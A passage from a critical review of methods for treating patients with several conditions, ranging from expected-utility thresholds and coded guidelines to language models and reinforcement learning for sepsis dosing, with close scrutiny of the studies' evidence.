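The value of each outcome should come from the patient. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected that measures such as five-year survival ignore patients' preferences, which can greatly change how treatments compare. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) show how large the effect can be for patients who have already had a clot and are deciding whether to keep taking an anticoagulant. Their diagnosis is certain, so the threshold concerns the risk of another clot. The drug is worth taking when that risk exceeds

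V × H / R

where V is how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot, H is the added risk of bleeding, and R is the share of clots that the drug prevents.

In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, the drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points and cut the risk of another clot by 81.2%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is therefore worthwhile if the risk of another clot without it is above 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. Two patients with the same 3% risk of another clot could therefore both be right to make opposite choices.

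### Objections to expected utility

Decision analysis ranks actions by expected utility, the average value of their outcomes weighted by probability. One objection is that doctors do not decide this way. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a clot in the lungs or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose treatment when its benefit was smaller relative to its harm, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that also included intuition and regret matched their choices better than expected utility did, even though the researchers had told them when treatment was justified. That model had an advantage, because the researchers used each participant's own answers about regret to set part of it.

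Regret theory, which says that people choose the action they expect to regret least if it turns out wrong, is the most common alternative to expected utility theory. Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024), in *Decision threshold models in medical decision making*, found it in 24 of the 68 papers in their review that named a theory. They excluded work based only on expected utility, so this count does not show which theory describes doctors best.

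Defenders of expected utility can reply that it is a standard for judging decisions, not a description of how people make them. Gouvernet and colleagues attribute a similar view to the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who called the theory normative but not prescriptive. On this view, a doctor can use it to check a decision without following its steps at the bedside, and doctors who depart from it may be making mistakes. If the 78-year-old would deeply regret a stroke that she could have prevented, her distress makes that outcome worse for her and so counts in the calculation, but the doctor's own fear of blame does not.

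Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) argue that expected utility also describes practice better once it includes patients' values. They note that their thresholds of 0.3% to 5.9% fit the risk levels in clotting guidelines, which class a risk of 3% or less as low, 15% as intermediate and more than 30% as high. This is weak support because the guideline figures cover five years, whereas the trial behind the thresholds lasted 6 to 12 months.

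Gouvernet and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the theory requires people to rank every possible outcome, and this is often difficult in medicine. The 78-year-old may be unable to say whether another year of knee pain would be worse than a 1% higher risk of dialysis. She might also refuse any added risk of dialysis, no matter how much pain relief she would get. Expected utility can represent that preference only if dialysis is infinitely bad, in which case she should avoid anything that raises the risk even slightly. Few people live like that, so she may mean that the added risk would have to be very small.

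Her difficulty in ranking the outcomes is a stronger objection, but the doctor does not always need an exact ranking. Allenbrand suggests varying the values over a plausible range and reporting where the best action changes. If one action is best throughout the range, her uncertainty does not affect the choice. Otherwise, she and her doctor need to discuss the values at which the best action changes.

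Critics also correctly point out that people are bad at estimating probabilities and cannot measure values accurately. But doctors who leave the numbers out still rely on such estimates implicitly. A doctor who treats patients only when the probability of disease is above 25% is acting as if the benefit of treatment were three times the harm. Writing the numbers down lets a colleague or the patient dispute them, but it can also make guesses look more precise than they are, particularly if the doctor reports one result without a range.

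The method relies on averages, but each patient has only one outcome. Gouvernet and colleagues think this is why people accept it more readily for public health programmes than for individual decisions. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) reply that doctors can measure risk only in groups and have no better way to tailor treatment. Their argument is convincing if the group resembles the patient, but groups rarely resemble the 78-year-old.

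Habbema expected experienced doctors to use formal analysis selectively and to change its conclusions, sometimes radically, when it left out something important. He did not intend decision theory to automate care. Software could do the calculation for the 78-year-old instantly, but it would need the same probabilities and values, and its speed would not make a guess such as −6 more reliable.

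## Decisions from explicit rules

Decision analysis needs probabilities and values that doctors rarely have. Rule-based systems need less information at the bedside, because experts have already decided what a doctor should do in each situation and written it down. This works best when the experts could foresee the situation, which is hard for a patient like the 78-year-old, who has four long-term conditions and a possible infection.

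### From MYCIN to coded guidelines

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Each of its several hundred rules linked a few findings to a conclusion, such as the likely bacterium, with a number showing how strongly the findings supported it. In a blinded test, *Antimicrobial selection by a computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists judged the treatments proposed for ten patients with meningitis. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, and none of the doctors in the comparison scored higher.

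INTERNIST-1 was designed to diagnose patients across all of internal medicine, including those with several diseases at once. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 difficult published cases. It did about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in print. Its developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it could not reason about the order of events or build a differential diagnosis that spanned several problem areas.

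Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, argue that early programs failed to spread because of their interfaces, which required doctors to enter every finding in a fixed code, and not because of their reasoning. That is plausible for MYCIN but fits INTERNIST-1 less well, given what its developers found.

Later researchers turned from imitating experts to encoding published guidelines in a form that a program can run on a patient's data, known as computer-interpretable guidelines. PROforma, a language for writing them, uses four kinds of task: enquiries collect information, decisions choose between options, actions do something to the patient or the record, and plans put the other tasks in order. GLARE, an Italian system, represents guidelines in a similar way. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) describes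 Clinical Quality Language as the current standard. People can read it, computers can run it, and American quality programmes use it widely. But specialists still have to turn each guideline's ambiguous prose into strict logic by hand, which is slow.

### Combining guidelines for one patient

Encoding guidelines one at a time doesn't resolve the conflicts between them. Kogan, Tu and Peleg (2018) reported in *Goal-driven management of interacting clinical guidelines for multimorbidity patients* that no one had yet demonstrated a way to integrate several coded guidelines. The method they were developing became GoCom, short for Goal Comorbidities, which Kogan, Peleg and colleagues (2022) describe in *GoCom*. The 78-year-old's case can illustrate how it works.

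GoCom starts when someone records a new diagnosis or treatment. It retrieves recommendations for the patient from guidelines written in PROforma and arranges them in a tree of goals for each condition, with the broad goal at the top and the specific treatment goals at the ends of the branches. The tree for her knees might have "walk without pain" at the top and "take an anti-inflammatory" or "take paracetamol" further down. The tree for her heart failure might run from "breathe easily" to "remove excess fluid" to "take furosemide". The developers call the set of trees a patient forest.

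The program then looks for clashes, using stored knowledge of what each drug treats and what it does to the body. Ibuprofen clashes with both her furosemide and her anticoagulant, so the program searches for another way to meet the goal of walking without pain. It tries to satisfy as many goals in the forest as possible with the fewest negative effects. Paracetamol would meet the pain goal without these clashes, so the compatible set is paracetamol, furosemide and the anticoagulant. The doctor sees this set with an explanation.

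The problem is easy when there is an alternative drug, but often there isn't one. A larger dose of furosemide might clear fluid from a patient's lungs but damage her kidneys, so giving it and withholding it each serve one goal. Counting goals produces a tie, so someone has to rank them.

Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, build that ranking into the method. They give each recommendation a strength from −1 ("must not") through 0 ("may") to 1 ("must"), and record which bodily property the action changes and in which direction. In their example, one guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory to reduce clotting, and another recommends against aspirin because it can make the stomach bleed. Aspirin is an anti-inflammatory, so the two recommendations contradict each other if no other anti-inflammatory is available. The program forms sets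 of recommendations without contradictions, so in that case no set can include both.

The choice between the sets depends on the patient and the doctor. If she would rather take aspirin than go without, the program follows the first recommendation. If she has no preference and her doctor thinks avoiding a bleed matters more than reducing clotting, it follows the second.

Čyras and Oliveira also mention the simpler option of giving a different anti-inflammatory, such as ibuprofen. This would be a poor choice for a patient with a bleeding stomach, since ibuprofen causes bleeding too. They meant the example to illustrate the logic, not to guide treatment. But a program in a clinic would make the same mistake if nobody had entered ibuprofen's effect on the stomach, and its output would still be free of contradictions.

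Some evidence suggests that such tools help beginners. In *A Goal-Oriented Methodology for Treatment of Patients with Multimorbidity*, Kogan, Peleg and colleagues tested GoCom on complex invented cases, first with ten final-year medical students and then with 27 students and interns. Participants' plans were more complete and more often correct when they used it. Neither test involved real patients. Experienced doctors might gain less, because they already know many of the treatment conflicts.

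Other systems are narrower in scope. *ROAD2H* deals with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in people who also have heart or kidney disease. It detects conflicts, such as a beta agonist (a drug that opens the airways) in a patient with angina, and suggests a different plan. A 2015 review, *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity*, found that most research systems were similarly built around one main condition with a few others added. Even a more comprehensive system needed a person to adapt the treatment when the patient had several conditions.

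### A conflict as a logic problem

A program can search for clashes across whole guidelines before any patient arrives. Xie and Du did this for SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Doctors first used them for diabetes and now also prescribe them for heart failure and chronic kidney disease, so several specialties have written guidelines on them. Two of the rules in the study are, in simplified form:

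- **Rule A:** if the patient has type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45, recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor.
- **Rule B:** if the patient has low blood pressure with symptoms, do not give an SGLT2 inhibitor.

The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values are worse. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but neither includes the other's condition. Xie and Du check whether the rules can conflict by using a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of facts could make a logical statement true. In the notation here, A and B stand for the conditions of the two rules, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

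| Question | Statement | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Could a patient meet both conditions? | A ∧ B | Yes: a diabetic with an eGFR of 40 who is dizzy from low blood pressure |
| Could a patient meet only the first? | A ∧ ¬B | Yes: the same patient with normal blood pressure |
| Could a patient meet only the second? | B ∧ ¬A | Yes: someone with low blood pressure and healthy kidneys |

The two groups of patients overlap, but neither contains the other, and the rules give opposite instructions about the same drug. Xie and Du call this a local conflict because it affects only the patients in the overlap. If one group contained the other, it would be an implication conflict, in which a rule for a subgroup contradicts a more general one. If the two groups were identical, it would be an intrinsic conflict. If no patient could meet both conditions, the rules would never conflict.

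A person can answer these questions for two rules. The study produced 565 rules, which form 159,330 pairs.

The example is close to the 78-year-old's situation. She has no diabetes, but her heart failure and kidney disease are both reasons to prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor, and tonight her blood pressure is low. The solver can establish that the two rules conflict for a patient like her, but not which should take priority, because neither rule includes a way to weigh long-term protection of the heart and kidneys against the immediate danger of low blood pressure. If she already took the drug, her doctor would probably pause it until her blood pressure recovered, an easy compromise that is in neither rule.

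Adding priorities, such as "immediate danger comes before long-term protection", could settle this pair and many others. It would not settle whether less knee pain is worth a slightly higher risk of dialysis, because patients reasonably differ on that. *The Ariadne principles*, a set of recommendations for family doctors, state that there may be no single best choice when a patient has several diseases and treatments, and that a decision shared with the patient can still end badly.

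### What twelve guidelines contained

Xie and Du took 12 guidelines from Chinese specialty societies for diabetes, cardiology, nephrology and geriatrics. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first matched the medical terms to standard codes, then turned the terms into statements that could be true or false of a patient, and finally combined the statements into rules. The solver compared the resulting rules.

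One of the study's authors, trained in both medicine and data science, checked all 565 rules against the original text and found 80.1% of them correct, counting partly correct rules as wrong. More than half of the errors came from missing context. For example, a recommendation in a section headed "Treatment for T2DM" could lose the condition that the patient has type 2 diabetes, and so would apply to everyone. Other errors confused one drug with another or reversed a numerical limit.

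After correcting the rules, Xie and Du mapped the conflicts among them. They report in the abstract that 90.6% of the conflicts were local, but their table lists 2,442 local, 115 implication and 37 intrinsic conflicts, which makes the local share 94.1% (2,442 of 2,594). Adding the 73 redundant pairs to the total lowers the share to 91.6%, which still does not match the abstract.

Both figures show that contradictions about the same patients are rare and that most conflicts arise where two groups of patients overlap. The share exaggerates the problem because it counts pairs of rules. Fifty rules in favour of a drug and 50 against it could produce 2,500 conflicting pairs, even if they all addressed the same few clinical questions. The count also doesn't show how many patients are in each overlap.

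The most striking result is the comparison with language models working alone, measured by F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of flagged conflicts that are real) with recall (the share of real conflicts that the system flags), and a perfect score is 1.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
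| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

Of the 97 conflicts in the test, the combined system found about 87 and GPT-5 about 18. The last row is the most informative because DeepSeek-V3.1 is also the model inside the combined system. It found about eight conflicts alone and about 87 when it only had to translate and the solver did the comparing. The gap was much smaller for spotting redundant rules (0.729 against 0.616).

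The system's advantage is probably smaller than measured. Xie and Du drew the test pairs from their own system's output, which experts then corrected, so conflicts the system had overlooked were unlikely to be included. The system found 90% of the conflicts in the test, which looks surprisingly high. If 80.1% of rules are correct and errors are independent, both rules are correct in only about 64% of pairs. The high recall may be partly because many errors don't hide a conflict. For example, a rule that has lost its diabetes condition still conflicts with a rule about low blood pressure. The choice of test pairs probably also raised recall.

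The test also included only 20 local conflicts, about a fifth of its total, although local conflicts make up 94% of those in the guidelines. It therefore provides the least evidence about local conflicts, which matter most for patients with several conditions.

The labels follow the solver's definitions. One of the paper's examples of an implication conflict is a pair of rules, one forbidding metformin below an eGFR of 30 and the other advising against it below 45. Most doctors would read these as sensible advice that gets stricter as kidney function declines. A language model that reported no conflict would be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

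Xie and Du's test provides good evidence that a solver made this language model far better at finding formal conflicts between rules. The test is too small and too closely tied to their own system to support their broader conclusion that translation into logic is "the only reliable path for conflict detection", and it covers only models from 2025.

### Where rules run out

Guidelines contain many terms that a doctor can interpret but a program can't. A guideline may tell the doctor to "consider" a drug in a "frail" patient if it is "tolerated". To encode this, someone has to choose a test for frailty and decide whether "consider" means that the program should recommend the drug or only list it. Xie and Du found cases in which the language model had turned "should be considered" into a firm recommendation. Two careful people could encode the same sentence differently, and the finished rule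 wouldn't show that there had been a choice.

Exceptions are worse, because often nobody has written them down. A heart failure guideline may not include a warning against starting a drug that lowers blood pressure in a patient who is close to collapse, because doctors already know not to do this, but a program needs an explicit rule. The missing-context errors in Xie and Du's audit are a mild version of this problem, since the condition was at least written in a heading.

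Rules also depend on information that may be missing from the record, such as the 78-year-old's ibuprofen use. The program has to treat a missing entry as "no", treat it as "unknown" or ask the doctor. Treating it as "no" is convenient but can be dangerous. If the program asks every time, a doctor with a breathless patient will soon stop answering.

Rules also have to be kept up to date. Older guidelines advised against SGLT2 inhibitors below an eGFR of 30, while newer ones put the limit at 20 or 25 or drop it for some uses. After each such change, every rule that contains the old number has to be found and revised. Combinations add to the work, and guideline developers describe the danger of getting lost in thousands of them in *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* Wang and colleagues found only a few existing frameworks for making decisions in multimorbidity, and most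 were at least five years old and had never been updated.

Language models could greatly reduce the work of encoding guidelines as rules and keeping those rules up to date. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes a method that turns the text of NICE guidelines into a model that can produce recommendations for a patient and explain them. Expert reviewers found that it translated most recommendations correctly. A program that gives advice unsupervised would need to be more accurate than that, and someone would still have to find the errors. But checking a draft is usually faster than writing hundreds of rules from scratch.

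A correct rule doesn't help if the doctor ignores its warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review of warnings that appear when doctors prescribe by computer, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of these overrides were probably right, because not every conflict is a reason to change treatment. But a doctor who has dismissed 30 pointless warnings in a shift may also dismiss the one about ibuprofen and the patient's anticoagulant. Showing fewer warnings would help, but designers would then have to decide which real risks to leave out.

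### Formulas against clinical judgement

Despite these problems, explicit rules have two considerable advantages. People can inspect and correct them, and each correction applies to every later patient. A rule also gives the same answer for the same case at any time of day.

The other advantage is that simple formulas predict surprisingly well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies,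 depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in only 6% to 16%. They kept their advantage over experienced clinicians, and it was larger when clinicians had also interviewed the person.

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. If he broke his leg this morning, anyone who knows about it should ignore the formula, which doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

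Meehl did not think this justified overriding formulas freely. Clinicians tend to see broken-leg exceptions too often, and if most of these exceptions are mistaken, they would do better to follow the formula every time. Grove and colleagues' results fit this view, since clinicians in many of the studies had information that the formula lacked and still did no better.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to patients with several conditions. Most of the studies concerned a single prediction that later proved right or wrong, whereas the doctor treating the 78-year-old has to choose among actions whose value depends partly on what the patient wants. Real exceptions are also likely to be more common in patients with several conditions. The diabetic woman's arthritis, which ruled out insulin injections, was an exception much like the broken leg, and no formula for choosing insulin would have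 included it. But doctors who treat complicated patients also have more chances to imagine exceptions where there are none. A sensible compromise is to let doctors override the rule but make them record why, so that someone can later check whether the exceptions were real.

### A success with sick children

The strongest evidence for explicit rules comes from a much narrower problem. ePOCT+ is a tablet program that guides health workers through assessing a sick child, from symptoms and examination to a few simple tests, and then recommends a diagnosis and treatment. CLIMB, a later test for language models, reuses it. The main purpose of ePOCT+ is to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, which promotes resistance in bacteria.

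In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 20 health facilities in Tanzania to use ePOCT+ and 20 to continue as usual. Across about 44,000 consultations, health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23% of those with ePOCT+ and 70% of those without it. The children treated with ePOCT+ did no worse, as about 4% in each group had not recovered or had become sicker a week later.

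Few systems in this field have shown such a large effect on what health workers did in a randomised trial with real patients. The program was only partly responsible, because the facilities also received training, feedback on their prescribing and equipment for the tests. The size of the effect also depends on the starting point, and 70% left far more room for improvement than there would be in a clinic that already prescribed carefully.

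The problem suited rules well. Most of the children had one short illness, the list of likely causes was limited, and a week was long enough to see whether a decision had done harm. Health workers could collect every input the program needed. None of this is true of the 78-year-old's case, so the trial provides little evidence about whether rules could manage her care.

### Language models as readers

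Some hybrid systems use a language model for reading and a formal model for making decisions. In MoBayes, built by Kesmen and colleagues, the language model turns what the patient says into coded findings and puts the program's questions into ordinary words. It has no access to the probabilities. A separate module updates them with Bayes' rule after each answer, then asks about the finding expected to be most informative. When the probability of one disease passes a set threshold, the module gives that disease as the diagnosis. If none does before the questions run out, it abstains. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but makes the module abstain more often.

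MoBayes also allows for hedged answers. If a patient says "I think I had a fever", the language model gives the finding a label such as "likely" or "uncertain", and the module gives it less weight than a definite yes.

Kesmen and colleagues compared MoBayes with language models that ran the whole consultation on their own, in tests of 50 simulated patients each. In one test, which used artificial records covering 49 diseases, MoBayes with the small model GPT-5.4-nano identified the right disease in 78% of patients. The much larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so in 60%. GPT-5.4 also performed far worse when the simulated patients were distrustful or dazed, while MoBayes's performance hardly changed.

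MoBayes had an advantage here because it took its probabilities from about a million records in the same artificial dataset. Another test removed that advantage by taking the probabilities from GPT-5.4-nano itself. MoBayes was right in 76% of cases, against 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60% for GPT-5.4. This suggests that separating the reading from the reasoning helps, although the lead over Gemini was five patients out of 50. On 100 cases of the same kind, however, one version of a rival system that leaves the reasoning to language models got 80% right, against 70% for MoBayes.

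A more serious weakness for someone like the 78-year-old is that the design divides probability among single diseases, so heart failure and pneumonia compete even when she has both. It would tend to name one of them or abstain. It also assumes that, once the disease is known, each finding is independent of the others, so it would count crackling sounds and fluid on a scan as two separate pieces of evidence. Kesmen and colleagues note that more elaborate models, including some that allow for several conditions, could replace this one, but they would need considerably more computation and more probabilities.

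MoBayes also uses only the part of an answer that bears on its question. If it asked the 78-year-old about her cough and she mentioned that she had been taking ibuprofen for her knees, it would discard the most useful thing she said. A language model reading the whole conversation could pick that up. MoBayes also stops at the diagnosis, so a doctor would still have to decide whether to give her furosemide.

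## Decisions learned from patient records

A program may be able to learn from doctors' past decisions even where nobody has written a rule. Suppose the 78-year-old does have an infection and it has led to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every few hours, her doctor must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Hospital records contain many thousands of these decisions and show which patients survived.

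### How a program learns a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make the series of decisions that earns the highest total reward, where the reward is a number for how well things turned out. The program learns a policy, which maps the patient's state at each moment to an action, such as a dose. A program learning a game can try random moves to see which ones win, but testing random treatments on patients would be unethical, so a medical program has to learn from records of what doctors have already tried.

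It starts by counting what happened to past patients in each state after each action. Suppose survival scores 100 and death −100, and that patients who become stable go on to average 60, while those who get worse average −20. If 60% of patients in the woman's state became stable after fluids, then fluids score (0.6 × 60) − (0.4 × 20) = 28. If 70% became stable after a vasopressor, it scores (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 20) = 36 and is the better choice. In general, the value of action a in state s is

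Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × V(s′)]

Here P is the probability of moving to state s′, r is the reward for arriving there, and V is the average score from then on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

The values 60 and −20 depend on how doctors treat the patient later. The program therefore starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates the value of every state under it, and switches to the best action in each state. It repeats the calculation and the switch until the policy stops changing. This is decision analysis applied to a series of decisions, with probabilities taken from patient records instead of a doctor's estimates.

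### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The program, called the AI Clinician, summarised 48 measurements every four hours and assigned the patient to one of 750 states. It then chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which gave 25 possible actions. Its only rewards were +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

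The policy scored 84.5 on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, and the doctors scored 56.9. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses were the least likely to die.

The score of 84.5 is hard to believe. Without discounting, it would mean that about 8% of patients died, and with discounting even fewer, but 16.4% actually died in hospital. If the score were right, better doses of two familiar treatments would have prevented about half the deaths or more. Yet according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

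### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No doctor had followed the AI Clinician's advice, so its developers had to estimate the results from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. The most common method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight

w = Π [π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)]

For each decision, the method takes the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received and divides it by the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiplying these ratios over a patient's stay gives that stay's weight. The policy's estimated value is the average of weight times reward across stays.

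Suppose each patient's stay involves ten decisions, and at each one the policy recommends a single action that doctors chose half the time. Only about one patient in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have received the recommended treatment throughout. That patient has a weight of 1,024, and any patient whose treatment differed from the policy even once has a weight of zero.

In a database of 10,240 patients, only about ten would count toward the estimate. If eight of them survived, the policy would score 60, but with seven survivors it would score 40. The score can also exceed its maximum of 100. If 13 patients followed the policy and all survived, it would be 130. Dividing by the total of the weights, instead of by the number of patients, keeps the score within range. The AI Clinician's developers used this version, called weighted importance sampling. It adds some bias and still relies on very few patients.

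Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how serious the problem is with real sepsis records. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned a similar policy from the same Boston database. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

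In one estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors ranked above all the others. Patients who received neither were the least ill and mostly survived, so their survival made the policy look effective.

They also tested whether a policy can be judged good because patients who received the doses it recommended were the least likely to die. A policy that chose doses at random produced much the same pattern, and so did one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to match the doses survivors received. The AI Clinician's similar result is therefore weak evidence that its advice was good.

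The policy was also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states again from a different random starting point, the new policy agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* that a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the original paper's runs. They built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum.

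They also objected to the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within one period. The summary would then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), fairly objecting that Jeter's version was a different model trained on selected patients, and that one patient proves little. They attributed the high score for giving no drugs to the evaluation method, which counts only healthier patients for that policy. That is probably right, but the same method produced the AI Clinician's score. They argued that their policy could not be favouring untreated patients because it gave more vasopressor than doctors did. This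 rules out one bias, but the score could still depend on a few unusual patients.

They also defended the policy's safety by showing that, in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That is reassuring about any single recommendation, but the policy as a whole is harder to evaluate because, if doctors choose each recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 receives two recommended actions in a row.

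Both sides made reasonable arguments about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to learn to treat low blood pressure immediately, which is hard to learn from a reward based only on survival. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce survival, and that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets. Both groups agreed that the AI Clinician was far from ready to direct treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how other researchers later built it into an interface for historical patient data and treatment recommendations.

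### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually raise it with norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to build a model, OVISS, that decides each hour only whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on the records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

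The model recommended starting vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when doctors started it). The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

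This study improves on the AI Clinician's in that the choice is simpler, the periods last one hour, and the researchers checked the result against patients from three separate datasets. But the association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when they discounted later rewards more heavily, used two-hour periods, or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Doctors also rarely followed the model's recommendations on timing. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the model recommended it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour.

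The reward may favour vasopressin whether or not it saves lives. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so 20 reductions could cancel out a death. Doctors already knew that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, and the model could earn points for that effect.

Murray and colleagues also note that the data didn't include antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A hospital team that watches its patients closely might start both antibiotics and vasopressin early, and the patients could survive because of the antibiotics. An unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were moderately associated, by a factor of about 1.46 each, with both treatment that matched the model's advice and survival. In randomised trials of vasopressin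 and similar drugs, the risk of death was only about 5% lower, and the data were also compatible with no benefit.

Other evidence points towards earlier treatment, but much of it has the same weakness. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* found fewer deaths among patients who started vasopressin while on low doses of norepinephrine. It used records from the same Boston hospital that supplied some of the OVISS test patients, so its support is not fully independent. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, argues that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit. A review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, describes the best timing as still uncertain.

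Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their model on new patients, and they say it needs randomised trials before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in real clinical settings. Randomly assigning patients to the model's advice or usual care would show whether following the advice saves lives, which more records of ordinary care cannot show.

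### Why several conditions make this harder

Patients with several conditions are common in these databases. In the AI Clinician's Boston data, 30.5% of patients had heart failure and 18.1% had chronic kidney disease. It is harder to find enough patients with the same combination of conditions who received different treatments. The training set had 13,666 admissions of about 14 periods each, or roughly 197,000 in total. Spread evenly over 750 states and 25 actions, these give about ten periods per state-action pair. Splitting the data further by which of the 78-year-old's four long-term conditions each patient had would make 16 groups, each averaging less than one period per pair.

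The states already reflect existing illness to some extent, and common situations have far more records than this average. But doctors tend to avoid giving large volumes of fluid to someone with heart failure, so there may be almost no patients like her who received that treatment, a problem researchers call missing overlap. The program's estimate then has to come from healthier patients, in whom fluid is less likely to build up in the lungs.

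Larger databases would help with missing overlap but not with confounding, which occurs when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. For example, if doctors usually avoid giving fluids to patients who look frail, without recording why, fluids could appear to improve survival even if they have no effect, because frail patients are more likely to die anyway.

| Patients | Given fluids | Deaths | Not given fluids | Deaths |
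|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 robust (10% die) | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 frail (40% die) | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| All 200 | 100 | 16 | 100 | 34 |

A program without data on frailty would estimate that fluids cut the death rate from 34% to 16%. Data from a million patients would narrow the margin of error without removing the bias. The bias can also make a treatment look less effective than it is. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because patients who had received aggressive treatment often died anyway. Doctors have more reasons to depart from standard treatment when patients have several conditions, and records are likely to leave out more of those reasons.

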